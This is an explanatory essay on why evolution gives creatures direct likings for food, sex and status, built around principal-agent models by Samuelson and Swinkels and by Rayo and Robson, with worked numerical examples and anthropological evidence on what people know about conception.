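# Why evolution makes creatures value food, sex and status for their own sake

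## What is the puzzle about liking food, sex and status for their own sake?

The evolution of preferences is a field on the border between economics and biology. Economists describe what a person wants with a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes, and they model the person as choosing the option with the highest expected score. They usually take that function as given, but researchers in this field study where it came from. Natural selection spreads inherited traits that lead to more surviving descendants. What an animal finds attractive or repellent is partly inherited, so what people want today should reflect what helped their ancestors reproduce.

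What people want loosely matches what helps them leave descendants. They like food, for example, and need it to survive and have children. But they also want it for its own sake. Someone who learned that tonight's dinner would make no difference to the number of their grandchildren would still want dinner, and much the same is true of sex with contraception or the admiration of strangers. In *Information, evolution and utility*, the economists Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) ask: if successful descendants are what counts, "why do people have utility for anything else?" A creature that wanted only descendants, and could reason, would still eat, but only as a means to that end, as a driver buys petrol to get somewhere.

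These wants can also work against reproduction. In *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, Rayo and Robson (2012) point out that people readily give up expected offspring to get more of other things. Their main evidence is the demographic transition, when incomes rose while birth rates fell. They rightly call this evidence prima facie, since parents with fewer children can do more for each one, and fewer births therefore do not by themselves prove a loss of reproductive success. Childlessness by choice is harder to explain as greater investment in each child.

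The familiar idea that modern life has changed too fast for old instincts may well explain why people's wants misfire now, but it assumes that people have separate wants for food and status in the first place. Chan (2026), in *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition*, attributes ultralow fertility, obesity and obsessive status pursuit to surroundings that changed faster than human adaptations could. But a person who cared only about descendants, and who understood supermarkets and contraception, would have adjusted to both as soon as they appeared. Samuelson and Swinkels similarly object that mismatch explains why many people struggle not to overeat, but not why things of no evident evolutionary value affect utility at all.

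### The terms, with a fruit stall

A person who has lived on bread and pasta for two weeks walks past a fruit stall. Their *fitness* is their expected number of surviving offspring, adjusted for quality, so that a sickly child with poor prospects counts for less than a healthy one. Their *utility* is whatever quantity their choices maximise, given their beliefs. The fruit is an *intermediate good* because it raises fitness only indirectly, by providing vitamins that improve health.

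The colour and smell of the fruit are a *signal*, a noisy observation about how likely an action is to succeed. Bright, fragrant fruit is usually good to eat but sometimes rotten in the middle. How much the person infers from the signal depends on their *prior belief*, which is what they believed before they looked, such as how much fruit matters to health and how often a good smell misleads. If the person craves the fruit more than they think its expected consequences justify, the excess is a *direct liking*. It can be negative, as with disgust.

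*Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) uses a balanced diet as an example for the same purpose. One person, with one body and a few years of meals to learn from, may never notice that variety is good for them, but the survival of many generations of their ancestors depended on it.

These definitions don't make utility and fitness the same quantity, though some authors have treated them as one thing that economists and biologists name differently. Schulz (2014) argues that the step from one to the other is compelling only in a special set of cases. Utility also doesn't have to be a feeling. Robson and Robalino repeat a classification in which it may be shorthand for the pattern of someone's choices, neural activity that drives those choices, or actual pleasure. The puzzle is easiest to picture with pleasure, but the models require only a quantity that steers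 choice.

### Wanting a thing, and wanting what it brings

Rayo and Robson contrast food, which people desire for its own sake, with money, which they desire for what it buys. A rough test of the difference is whether a good keeps its appeal when it no longer brings its usual benefits. Banknotes that no shop will accept quickly lose their appeal, but a sweetener without calories still tastes sweet.

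The line between ends and means is less clear than the test suggests. Jeremy Bentham, the utilitarian philosopher, counted wealth among the simple pleasures in 1789 but, as Rayo and Robson note, justified this by what wealth can buy. They also report that neuroscientists thought brain scans could not distinguish responses to money from responses to sex, until later imaging found subtle differences. Status is even harder to classify. Prestige appears on one of the lists of ends that Rayo and Robson cite, yet high standing also brings food, allies and mates, and a calculating person could seek it for those alone. In his survey *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, Robson (2001) found a biological origin for the concern with status eminently plausible but judged that nobody had yet given it a definitive treatment.

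The content of a desire also differs from the evolutionary reason for it. In an example that Rayo and Robson take from earlier experiments, partners with compatible immune systems appear to smell good, though nobody is born knowing that this compatibility can affect their children's health. The desire is for someone who smells nice, and the person who has it need never learn that it exists because of immune systems. Biologists call the mechanism that moves the animal the *proximate* cause and the selective advantage behind it the *ultimate* cause. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2023) reviews a family of models that link the two, in which individuals inherit preferences, preferences determine choices, and choices determine evolutionary success.

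"People like sex because it leads to children" correctly explains why the liking evolved, but it usually doesn't describe what people have in mind. The puzzle is about this difference, so it seems to disappear when the evolutionary explanation is confused with people's own motives.

### Nature as designer, the individual as agent

Most of the formal work is based on the principal-agent problem from the economics of the firm. An owner (the principal) wants profit but cannot be on the shop floor. The manager (the agent) is there every day and knows far more about operations. So the owner writes a contract that rewards the manager for certain results and leaves the decisions to them.

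In the evolutionary version, nature is the principal and the individual is the agent. Nature first "chooses" the individual's utility function based on regularities that have held for many generations, such as the value of fatty food as a source of energy. The individual is born with this function, then observes local facts that could not have shaped it, such as where the prey is today and how strong it looks, and picks the action with the highest expected utility. That action and chance together determine the individual's fitness. Rayo and Robson, borrowing a phrase, say the individual serves as nature's "eyes".

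The analogy is loose in important ways. An owner has to accept the manager's tastes, whereas nature in this analogy chooses the creature's. Owner and manager also have conflicting interests, since the manager would rather work less, and ordinary contract theory is largely about that conflict. In Rayo and Robson's model, nature and the creature have no such conflict to begin with. The difficulty is that nature has useful information but no direct way to pass it on, even though both would gain, whereas an owner who knew that a product was about to sell well would simply tell the manager.

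Saying that nature "chooses" a utility function is shorthand for a process of trial and error. Individuals inherit slightly different utility functions, and the functions that lead to better choices spread because their owners leave more offspring. Rayo and Robson say that their model is a metaphor for the long-run outcome of this process, which they do not model. Samuelson and Swinkels also treat evolution as a designer, and they give two conditions that justify doing so. First, the success of a utility function in their model does not depend on how common other functions are in the population. Second, fitness has a single peak, so a series of small mutations, each making steak a little more or less appealing, can reach the best function without a large, lucky one. If either condition fails, selection may stop short of the optimum or never settle, and treating evolution as a designer would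 be misleading.

The computer scientists Korb and Brumley (2015), in *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, also object that the economists count only an individual's own offspring and ignore inclusive fitness, the standard measure in biology, which also credits help given to relatives. That is a fair criticism of the models as accounts of altruism. It matters less for the puzzle about food, because food is a means to helping relatives reproduce as well as to having offspring. Their other objection is that the designer picture starts with a creature that already makes predictions and then adds likings to correct them, when feelings probably came before prediction. Robson's survey gives the same order. The reasoning creature with no direct likings is therefore best read as a standard of comparison, and it need not have existed.

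### A short history

The game theorist Ken Binmore introduced the principal-agent analogy in 1994. Robson took it up in the 2001 survey, where he also asked why utility should cover intermediate goods. He used it again in a companion model, *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001), which showed how a utility function lets individuals adapt quickly to gambles whose odds they do not know. Samuelson and Swinkels, who had a first draft by September 2000 and published in 2006, shifted the emphasis to individuals who misread the information they have. Robson and Samuelson's long handbook chapter, *The Evolutionary Foundations of Preferences*, appeared in 2011. Rayo and Robson circulated *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (2013) in November 2012 and revised it until April 2014. In the later version, they claimed that how strongly an individual likes a good depends on how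 little the individual knows about its significance, and they used the model to help explain the demographic transition. The statement by Robson and Robalino dates from June 2025. Cambridge University Press scheduled a book by Robson and Samuelson for 30 September 2026, also called *The Evolutionary Foundations of Preferences* (2026), whose second chapter is on the evolution of utility functions. The publisher's description focuses on population growth rates and pleasure, and does not mention the argument from missing information.

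### What a fully informed individual would want

Suppose an individual understood what leads to what in its world, and how often. Samuelson and Swinkels show that such an individual would do strictly better with a utility function that counts only expected descendants than with one that also puts weight on eating or sex.

Suppose a woman knows, correctly, that climbing a cliff for honey would lower her expected number of surviving offspring from 2.00 to 1.98. If she values only offspring, she stays on the ground. If she also likes honey for its own sake, and that liking is worth 0.05 offspring to her, she climbs and loses 0.02 offspring on average. If the climb instead raised her expected number to 2.02, she would climb with or without the liking. So the liking changes her decision only when the options are close, and any change it makes lowers her expected number of offspring. A distaste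 for honey would also do harm, by keeping her on the ground in some cases where climbing would raise that number.

Full understanding in this sense requires only that the woman draw the right conclusions from the signals she gets, so that her estimates are correct on average whatever she has observed. She may still fall, or find the hive empty. Rayo and Robson reach the same benchmark by considering an individual who has both nature's long-run information and its own local information. That individual could simply maximise offspring, and its aims would match nature's exactly. Rayo and Robson then set the case aside as unrealistic for humans.

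Someone who fully understood the world could use fitness to guide their choices, because they could forecast their grandchildren without waiting for them to arrive. One objection is that even full knowledge would not make fitness a usable guide. *Fitness maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk*, which develops its own principal-agent model, rejects fitness as a yardstick for decisions because it plays out over longer than the decision-maker's life. But this delay is a problem because it deprives the individual of feedback to learn from, which makes it one more source of ignorance.

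Other people are a more serious exception. Alger and Weibull (2019), in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, conclude that evolution favours individuals who care only about their own payoff when preferences are private and the population is large and well mixed. When everyone can see what everyone else wants, evolution works against such individuals in virtually every kind of strategic interaction. A man known to fly into a rage when cheated gets cheated less, even if the rage harms him badly on the rare occasions when he acts on it. His anger commits him to retaliating, which would benefit him however well he understood the world. A set of lecture slides, *Recent Developments in Evolution*, points out that someone who faked the rage and privately cared only about payoffs would do better still, and that once faking can evolve too, the results become hard to predict. The dispute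 bears on status more than on food, because food does not respond to the preferences of the person eating it.

When nobody else is reacting to an individual's choices, the benchmark implies that any explanation for liking things for their own sake must identify something the individual does not know. Robson suggests that this is information a person could learn only by having far more children than anyone has. Samuelson and Swinkels point to how far each signal should be trusted. Rayo and Robson point to regularities, such as the value of food, that have held over evolutionary time but that an individual could establish only with great difficulty.

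## Why can an individual not work out for itself what raises its fitness?

Offspring arrive too rarely for an individual to learn much from them about what raises its fitness. Robson raised this small-sample problem in his 2001 survey, and Robson and Robalino illustrate it with a choice between two options. Option A gives two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3. Option B has the reverse odds, so A is better, but the individual doesn't know that. It tries each option once and commits to whichever gave more offspring, or tosses a coin if they tie.

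This leads to the wrong choice, B, a third of the time. B beats A with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. They tie with probability 4/9, and the coin picks B in half of those ties, which adds another 2/9.

An individual born preferring A never makes this mistake, as long as A stays the better option. It can expect 5/3 offspring, or about 1.67. The experimenter can expect 2/3 × 5/3 + 1/3 × 4/3 = 14/9, or about 1.56, from the option it settles on. An individual born preferring B can expect only 4/3, or about 1.33. Suppose offspring inherit their parent's type and the three types start out equally common. After ten generations, those born preferring A outnumber the experimenters by about two to one and those born preferring B by about nine to one, even though no individual has worked out that A is better.

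An individual could try the options more than once, but the error in its estimates of their effects on fitness would shrink slowly, and every trial would use up part of its reproductive life.

| Trials of each option | Chance of settling on B | Average offspring born during the trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 3 |
| 3 | 21% | 9 |
| 10 | 6% | 30 |
| 30 | 0.4% | 90 |

Few women have nine children. Aka and Ngandu women, from two neighbouring peoples of the Central African Republic, have five or six live births each and lose 35–45% of their children (Hewlett and Hewlett, 2010, *Sex and Searching for Children among Aka Foragers and Ngandu Farmers*). A woman there would usually finish her childbearing years before completing three trials of each option, and would still have about a one in five chance of choosing wrongly.

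Most options also differ less in fitness than A and B do. Suppose that one way of living gives an average of 2.0 surviving offspring and another gives 2.2, and that the number for each person follows a Poisson distribution, so the variance equals the mean. If *n* people live each way, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(4.2/*n*). A conventional test, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, needs the true difference to be about 2.8 standard errors. Setting 0.2 = 2.8 × √(4.2/*n*) shows that the test needs roughly 820 lifetimes for each option.

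Yet natural selection acts strongly on a difference that no individual could detect. If people with an inherited preference for the better option have 10% more surviving offspring than everyone else, their share of a large population grows from 1% to half in about fifty generations.

People can also learn from their neighbours' births, which the example leaves out. This helps, but not enough, because an Aka camp has only 25 to 35 people, far fewer than the 820 needed for each option, and those people also differ in age, health and luck.

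### Delay, mixed causes and rare disasters

Each trial in the example produces a clear result, but sex usually doesn't. Samuelson and Swinkels cite an estimate that a random sexual encounter has about a 2% chance of leading to a successful birth, and note that the chance varies with the partner's age and health. At that rate, a person who had sex fifty times would still have a 36% chance of producing no births.

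*Is Low Male Fertility Adaptive?* (Amory, 2026) gives a similar figure of about 3% for the chance that a single act leads to pregnancy in a fertile couple. The average couple needs 17 to 35 acts over two to six months to conceive. Odds this low are largely limited to humans. In dogs, cattle, mice and many other mammals whose females show when they are fertile, a single mating leads to pregnancy more than half the time.

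Even a large change in behaviour makes little visible difference. *Sexual intercourse frequency and fecundability*, a study of planned pregnancies in Norway, compared women who had sex more than four times a week with women who had it less than once a week. The first group took 3.7 months on average to conceive and the second took 4.8. The sample included only women who eventually conceived, but even among them, no couple could infer much from conceiving a month sooner.

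The delay between an act and its result also makes the cause hard to identify. *Metaphor in Comparative Studies, Or, The Folklore of Anthropology* (Vaz da Silva, 2021) discusses the work of the folklorist Sidney Hartland, who pointed out in 1910 that pregnancy becomes visible only weeks or months after the sex that caused it. People could attribute the pregnancy to anything that happened in between.

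Diet is harder still, because many foods act at once. If a woman either eats or avoids each of just ten foods, there are 1,024 possible diets, and their effects on a birth are hard to separate from those of infection, age and chance. Samuelson and Swinkels conclude that nobody could learn by trial and error which nutrients lead to healthy births in time to use the knowledge.

Famine can follow many generations of plenty. If a famine strikes in one year out of a hundred, independently of the years before, two in three people who live forty years will never see one. They will conclude from experience that body fat is a useless burden. Some mistakes also kill an individual before it can learn from them, and Samuelson and Swinkels use this to explain why people fear snakes more than mushrooms.

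### What animals understand about reproduction

None of this would matter much if individuals simply understood that sex leads to children.

Researchers have hardly studied whether any other animal knows that sex leads to offspring. The anthropologist Holly Dunsworth wrote in Scientific American's *What Animals Know about Where Babies Come from* that she found no literature on it, so she argued from what apes can and cannot do in other areas. The primatologist Daniel Povinelli studied chimpanzees that had learned to sort objects by the effort of lifting them. When they had to sort the objects without lifting them first, they did no better than chance. This suggests that they did not think of weight as a hidden property of objects, and conception is hidden too. Apes do save tools for later, but the planning that researchers have observed covers a few days at most, whereas an ape pregnancy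 lasts nearly as long as a human one. An ape that made the connection between sex and birth would also have no language to pass it on.

A male gorilla that takes over a group often kills the infants of the male he defeated and later spares his own. Dunsworth argues that he can do this without knowing which infants are his. Males that behave this way leave more descendants, and familiarity or hormonal changes could be enough to calm him by the time his own young are born.

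The argument is indirect, because an ape that fails a test about weight might still understand where babies come from, and Dunsworth accepts that apes may be capable of abstract reasoning that nobody has detected. But to work out that sex leads to babies, an animal would need to reason about a hidden cause and connect it to an effect many months later, and there is no good evidence that any ape can do both. Animals therefore probably don't know that sex leads to babies.

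### What people know, and how recently

That is much less safe to assume about humans. Early anthropologists reported that some peoples did not know that men had any part in making children. The best-known cases were the Aranda of central Australia, who said that spirit children entered women from rocks and waterholes, and the Trobriand Islanders, whom Bronislaw Malinowski studied. Hartland used his point about delay to argue that early humans had long been ignorant of this, and that some living peoples still were.

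Vaz da Silva argues that these observers found ignorance largely because they expected to find it. Malinowski himself published evidence that suggests otherwise. Trobrianders told him that pigs copulate and the female then gives birth, and that a woman who had never had intercourse could not have a child, but he explained these remarks away.

Hiatt (1996), in *Conception and misconception*, reviews the Australian reports and is more cautious. Fieldworkers disagreed about whether people knew that sex leads to birth, and the answers they got depended on whom they asked and in what circumstances. Lloyd Warner returned from his first trip to Arnhem Land convinced that the Murngin knew nothing about the physical side of conception, because fathers had told him that their children came to them as spirits in dreams. On his second trip he asked several old men what semen was for. They looked at him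 in disbelief and said that it made babies. Warner concluded that they had always known this but found the origin of a person's spirit far more interesting. Hiatt doubts that every report of ignorance can be dismissed this way, but the reports are weak support for a general claim that people without modern science don't connect sex with birth.

The Aka and Ngandu do connect sex with having children. Hewlett and Hewlett interviewed 56 adults, who mostly described frequent sex as work, done to "search for a child". One Aka woman told them: "It is fun to have sex, but it is to look for a child." These people sound rather like the reasoning creature of the previous section, which treats sex as a means to descendants. But children are not their only motive. Many of the men looked for other partners while custom barred them from sex with a wife who had recently given birth, and one said he would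 then be seeking pleasure, not children.

Their knowledge is also only partly right. Both peoples believe that repeated sex helps the fetus to grow, and Hewlett and Hewlett found similar ideas in many other societies. In lowland South America, many peoples hold that several men can jointly father one child. *Co-father relationships among the Suruí (Paiter) of Brazil* reports 61 Amazonian societies with this traditional belief and only 24 that recognise a single father. Hiatt notes that Western scientists did not properly understand fertilisation until the nineteenth century either.

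Even couples who want a child can mistime sex. The fertile window usually opens about five days before ovulation and closes within a day after it, according to the review *Fertility Awareness-Based Methods for Women's Health and Family Planning*. *Coital Frequency and the Probability of Pregnancy in Couples Trying to Conceive*, a study of Japanese couples who wanted a first child, found no intercourse during the fertile period in 58 of 319 recorded cycles (18%). A randomised trial, *Increased Likelihood of Pregnancy Using an App-Connected Ovulation Test System*, found that women who used a home test to identify their fertile days were more likely to become pregnant within two cycles. The test could hardly have helped if couples had already known which days mattered.

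People today know that sex leads to children, so ignorance of that fact cannot be why they still enjoy sex. That ignorance may be why the enjoyment first evolved, because the enjoyment is almost certainly older than the knowledge. Even after people learned that sex leads to children, they did not know how often, when and with whom to have sex to raise their fitness, and to some extent they still don't.

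Knowledge of diet is patchier. Everyone knows that people who don't eat will die, but it is less clear which foods help a pregnancy. Samuelson and Swinkels estimate that a summary of what science knows about nutrition would fill thousands of pages and would probably still guide people less well than their own tastes do. They add that researchers had only recently explained why pregnant women go off certain foods, some of which contain toxins that can cross the placenta. This is mostly informed judgement, and nobody seems to have surveyed beliefs about diet and fertility as anthropologists have surveyed beliefs about paternity. Hiatt does mention that women on Cape York, in northern Australia, used certain plants as contraceptives because they thought the plants kept semen out. A belief like that is easy to form, but a woman could have checked it only against her own few pregnancies and those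 of the women around her.

### Why meals are easier to learn from than births

The odds in the table could also describe two berry bushes, A and B, that yield one or two handfuls per visit. A forager might visit each bush thirty times in a few weeks, and it would then pick the worse one only 0.4% of the time. It would need about ninety offspring to reach the same accuracy by counting births.

Robson and Robalino build this into a model of foraging. An individual chooses which food to look for and where, and each attempt succeeds with some fixed probability. They then make the attempts more and more frequent and each portion smaller, so that total consumption stays comparable. In the limit, luck averages out and each choice gives a steady flow of food. Food also gives quick feedback, because taste is immediate and fullness follows soon after the meal, which leaves little time for other events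 to obscure the effect of a choice. Births are much rarer, so machine-learning researchers would call them a sparse reward.

Animals learn well from feedback of this kind. Robson describes an experiment in which great tits, small woodland birds, chose between two options with unknown chances of paying off. The birds gave up some immediate reward to find out more about each option, and they came within 5% of the highest payoff any strategy could have achieved. Crows that crack walnuts by dropping them on hard surfaces may likewise be repeating what worked when they were hungry before, without understanding why it works.

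But a great tit can learn in this way only because it already wants food. It can learn from its meals which option provides food more often, but however many it eats, it can't learn from them that eating leads to chicks.

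## How does a direct liking correct a mistaken estimate?

A creature that underestimates how much a meal helps it reproduce will turn down some food it should eat. If it also enjoys eating, it will eat some of that food, even though it still misjudges what the food is worth. Samuelson and Swinkels's 2006 model shows how strong the enjoyment should be.

### Accept or reject

The individual in the model makes a single decision, which is whether to accept or reject an option. It might find a steak with a jealous rival nearby and have to choose whether to eat. It succeeds, meaning it survives long enough to reproduce, with probability *p* if it accepts and *q* if it rejects. Both probabilities vary from one encounter to the next, because the rival may be strong or weak, and going hungry is more dangerous in a drought. If they never varied, selection could favor whichever action was better, and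 the individual would have nothing to judge.

The individual can't observe *p* or *q*. It gets a noisy signal of each and converts the signal into an estimate, using a rule that Samuelson and Swinkels call φ. A more encouraging signal always leads to a higher estimate, as it should, but the individual applies the same rule to every signal, no matter how reliable it is. Most of the model's results depend on this restriction. The symbol δ stands for the individual's estimate of *p* minus its estimate of *q*, so accepting looks better when δ is positive.

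Success gives the individual a utility of 1 and failure gives 0. Accepting adds a utility of *y*, the direct liking, whether or not the individual then succeeds. Because success is worth 1, *y* can be compared directly with a change in the chance of success. An individual with *y* = 0.1 will eat the steak unless it expects eating to lower its chance of success by 10 percentage points or more. In general, it accepts when *y* + δ > 0, where δ is the change it expects in its chance of success. If *y* is negative, the individual dislikes accepting and does so only when it expects a gain larger than the size of that dislike.

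### Where to set the bar

Samuelson and Swinkels's first proposition says that the *y* that maximises fitness satisfies

E[*p* − *q* | δ = −*y*] = 0.

The left-hand side is the true average advantage of accepting, across all encounters in which the individual estimates that advantage at −*y*. In these encounters, the liking exactly offsets the estimated disadvantage, so the individual is undecided. The best liking therefore makes the individual undecided exactly when the two actions are, on average, equally good.

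To prove this, write *m*(*t*) for E[*p* − *q* | δ = *t*], the true average advantage when the individual's estimate is *t*, and *g*(*t*) for how often that estimate occurs. An individual that always rejected would succeed at the average rate E[*q*]. Each time it accepts instead, its chance of success changes by *p* − *q*. Its overall success rate is therefore

*W*(*y*) = E[*q*] + ∫ *m*(*t*) *g*(*t*) d*t*, taken over all *t* > −*y*.

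Raising *y* slightly makes the individual accept in a few more encounters, all with estimates very close to −*y*, so *W* changes at the rate *m*(−*y*) *g*(−*y*). If *m*(−*y*) is positive, a stronger liking would help, because the individual is turning down options that it would on average do better to accept; if it is negative, a weaker liking would help. Neither change helps when *m*(−*y*) is zero, which is the condition in the proposition.

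The proof needs one assumption, that *m*(*t*) never falls as *t* rises. In other words, when accepting looks better to the individual, it must on average be better, or at least no worse. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that this assumption can fail even if a better signal about each option always means that the option is better.

Suppose that a good sign about eating raises the individual's estimate of *p* from 0.4 to 0.7, while the true average rises only from 0.50 to 0.51. A good sign about going without raises its estimate of *q* from 0.4 to 0.6, while the true average rises from 0.3 to 0.7. With no good signs, δ is 0 and accepting is better by 0.20. With both good signs, δ rises to 0.1, but accepting is worse by 0.19. With only the good sign about eating, δ is 0.3 and accepting is better by 0.21. The individual should therefore accept when δ is 0 or 0.3 but not when it is 0.1, which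 is impossible with a single bar. If all four combinations of signs are equally common, a slight liking works best, a moderate dislike works nearly as well, and values in between do much worse. A population that started with the dislike could not reach the liking by small improvements.

When the assumption holds, the best *y* depends only on the individual's errors at the margin, where the two actions look equally good to it. If its estimates are accurate everywhere, *m*(*t*) = *t* and the best liking is zero, as in the honey example. The best liking is also zero for an individual that exaggerates every difference by a factor of two, so that an apparent advantage of 20 points is really 10. This individual still picks the better action, so a liking could only make its choices worse. A liking helps an individual that is pessimistic at the margin, meaning that accepting is on average the better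 action there. If the individual is optimistic at the margin, selection favours a dislike.

Errors in an estimate don't matter when the decision isn't close, because they don't change what the individual does. A starving animal may greatly underestimate the danger of going without food, but it eats anyway.

### An example with numbers

In one of Samuelson and Swinkels's examples, the probability *p* that applies if the individual accepts is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the individual observes it perfectly. The probability *q* that applies if it rejects is always 1/3, but the individual's signal about it is a random number between 0 and 1, unrelated to *q*. The individual takes both signals at face value, so δ is *p* minus that random number.

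If δ = *t* and *t* is positive, *p* must be at least *t*, and it is equally likely to be anywhere between *t* and 1. Its average is then (1 + *t*)/2. If *t* is negative, *p* lies between 0 and 1 + *t*, and its average is again (1 + *t*)/2. Subtracting the true value of *q* gives

E[*p* − *q* | δ = *t*] = (1 + *t*)/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 + *t*/2.

When the individual thinks the two actions are equally good (*t* = 0), accepting is actually better by 1/6, about 17 percentage points. The expression equals zero at *t* = −1/3, so the best liking is *y* = 1/3.

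The table compares an individual with no liking, one with the best liking, and one that has no liking but knows that *q* is 1/3.

| | No liking | Liking of 1/3 | Knows *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | 50.0% | 77.8% | 66.7% |
| Rejects when accepting is better | 22.2% | 5.6% | 0% |
| Accepts when rejecting is better | 5.6% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Success rate | 50.0% | 52.5% | 55.6% |

Without a liking, the individual rejects too often, because its random signal averages 1/2 and makes rejecting look better than it is. The liking triples the number of mistaken acceptances but cuts the number of mistaken rejections to a quarter, and the success rate rises from 1/2 to 85/162. (The individual doesn't have to be biased on average for this to work. In another of their examples both estimates are right on average, and selection still favours a dislike.)

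Knowing *q* would raise the success rate by 1/18, and the liking recovers only four ninths of that. The rest is lost because the random signal still affects the individual's decisions. The signal can make rejecting look far too good or far too bad, but the liking adds the same 1/3 every time. A liking works better against a constant error. If the individual had no signal about *q* and always believed *q* was 1/2, it would accept whenever *p* was above 1/2 and succeed 54.2% of the time. A liking of 1/6 would lower that threshold to 1/3, the correct value, and raise the success rate to 55.6%.

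In the 2012 draft of their model, Rayo and Robson show that a more flexible liking can lead to the best choice that nature's and the individual's combined information allows. Their individual chooses how much of something to do, and the best amount rises steadily with what it observes. Each amount therefore corresponds to one observation, and the liking can take a different value for each amount. In Samuelson and Swinkels's example, a single number has to serve for all of the many pairs of signals that produce the same δ.

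### How selection finds the right strength

Selection doesn't need to calculate any of this. In the example, the success rate for a liking between 0 and 1 works out at

*W*(*y*) = 1/2 + *y*(1 − *y*)²/6,

which rises smoothly from 50% at *y* = 0 to its maximum at *y* = 1/3, then falls back to 50% at *y* = 1. An individual with *y* = 1 accepts every time, so a craving that overrides all judgement does no better here than having no liking at all.

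A mutation that raises *y* from 0 to 0.01 increases the success rate from 50% to about 50.16%. If every success leads to the same number of offspring, carriers will grow from 1% to half of a large population in about 1,400 generations. More small mutations can then raise *y* further.

Selection weakens as the liking approaches its best value. Any *y* from 0.2 to 0.5 gives a success rate within 0.4 percentage points of the maximum, so chance could easily leave a small population some way from the best value. The model therefore predicts the direction of a liking more reliably than its exact strength.

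Evolving in small steps can also leave a species with a liking and a mistaken belief that compensate for each other. Suppose the population in the example has evolved a liking of 1/3, and a mutation then gives one individual the correct value of *q*. That individual will accept whenever *p* + 1/3 > 1/3, which is practically always, and its success rate will fall from 52.5% to 50%. A mutation that removes only the liking also lowers the rate to 50%. Only an individual with both mutations does better, at 55.6%.

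In a sexual species, such an individual will almost certainly mate with one that has neither mutation. If its offspring inherit the two mutations independently, only one in four will have both. Waldman (1994), in *Systematic Errors and the Theory of Natural Selection*, showed that sexual inheritance can make a second-best adaptation stable, and used this to explain why people make systematic errors. Herold and Netzer (2023), in *Second-best probability weighting*, attribute Waldman's result to this kind of dilution. They also describe a model by Jeffrey Ely in which a complex species never reaches the best design, because small local improvements are much more likely than a complete redesign.

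Herold and Netzer reverse Samuelson and Swinkels's approach of taking beliefs as given and finding the best likings: they take distorted values as given and find the best beliefs. Their decision-maker undervalues large gains and losses relative to small ones. Mistakes are again likely in close decisions, and in a close gamble the larger payoff has the smaller probability. Overestimating small probabilities therefore partly makes up for undervaluing large payoffs. Herold and Netzer conclude that teaching people to judge probabilities correctly could make their decisions worse if their values stayed the same.

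### Why courtship needs no liking of its own

Courtship can matter a great deal for reproduction, but Samuelson and Swinkels argue that an animal doesn't always need to like it. If the animal likes sex and knows which behaviour leads to it, it will court in order to have sex.

Suppose a male bird values mating at 0.05, which matches what mating contributes to his fitness, and correctly expects one display in five to lead to mating. A display is then worth 0.01 to him, so he will perform it if he thinks it lowers his chance of survival by less than one percentage point. If he also had a liking of 0.02 for displaying itself, he would accept a risk of up to three percentage points, even though the display still contributes only 0.01 to his fitness.

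A direct liking for display would help if he misjudged how well display worked. If he thought that only one display in twenty led to mating, he would value a display at 0.0025, and an additional liking of 0.0075 would bring the value back to 0.01. Samuelson and Swinkels speculate that moths have a similar liking for flying towards light, because they can't work out that it will bring them into contact with other moths. In general, how far direct likings extend along a chain of causes should depend on how much of the chain the animal understands.

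### How much depends on the assumptions

Each decision an animal makes can affect how much it enjoys the next. *The evolution of decision and experienced utility* (Robson and Samuelson, 2011) studies a setting in which selection favours adjusting an individual's utility to its past experience. An individual that foresees these adjustments may choose badly as a result. For example, an animal that expects a feast today to spoil its enjoyment of food tomorrow might eat too little today. Robson and Samuelson find that selection can reduce this conflict by separating the utility that drives a choice from the utility the individual later experiences. This separation may be why people often expect to enjoy things more than they do. The simpler model uses a single *y* for both utilities, so it explains choices better than the feelings that follow them.

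Korb and Brumley object more strongly to the lack of memory. They read the model as limiting the individual to what it perceives at the moment, and they call it absurd to suppose that evolution would make no use of memory. This is only partly fair, because the model doesn't specify where a signal comes from, so a signal could include the memory of last year's drought. But the individual can't learn from experience that one of its signals is worthless and start to ignore it. Such learning would reduce the need for direct likings, but only where mistakes do little harm and feedback is quick.

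The model also leaves out other individuals. Its *p* and *q* don't depend on what anyone else likes, which is why a single best *y* exists. This is reasonable for an animal eating plentiful leaves, but less so for one that wants a carcass, because the chance of getting hurt rises with the number of rivals who want it. The best liking for meat then depends on how much others like it, and selection may produce a craving that leaves the whole population worse off. Alger and Weibull add that the outcome depends on who meets whom. If individuals with a rare new preference meet each other unusually often, for instance because relatives live close together, evolution favours a partly Kantian concern, which gives some weight to what would happen if others acted the same way. Robson and Robalino, whose foraging model also covers one individual at a time, accept that a full account must eventually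 include social interaction.

The most important assumption is that the individual uses a single rule for all signals. Without it, the individual could use the correct rule for each signal and would need no direct likings. Samuelson and Swinkels concede that a single rule is obviously unrealistic. They defend it as a simple way to model a limit they consider equally obvious, that any creature has far fewer ways of processing information than situations to use them in.

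Experiments on people support a weaker version of this. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, tested how 500 people revised their beliefs in response to signals of 16 different strengths. The participants reacted roughly in proportion to a signal's strength, measured in log odds, raised to the power 0.76. A power of 0 would mean reacting equally to every signal, and a power of 1 would mean adjusting fully for reliability, as a perfect reasoner would. On the fitted curve, people treat a signal that is right 51% of the time as if it were right about 52% of the time, which doubles its weight, and treat one that is right 90% of the time as if it were right only about 83% of the time.

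The same pattern appeared in sports betting and stock options trading, so it isn't limited to an artificial task with small rewards. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* offers an explanation similar to the single rule, which is that people start with an idea, based on experience, of how informative signals usually are, and adjust it only partly to the signal in front of them.

People adjust for reliability, but not enough. They also improve with practice, since participants with more experience of the task made smaller errors. But the main experiment used signals whose reliability people could work out, and an animal deciding whether to skip a meal has no such signals. The experiment therefore probably understates how coarse judgement is in the decisions the model is about.

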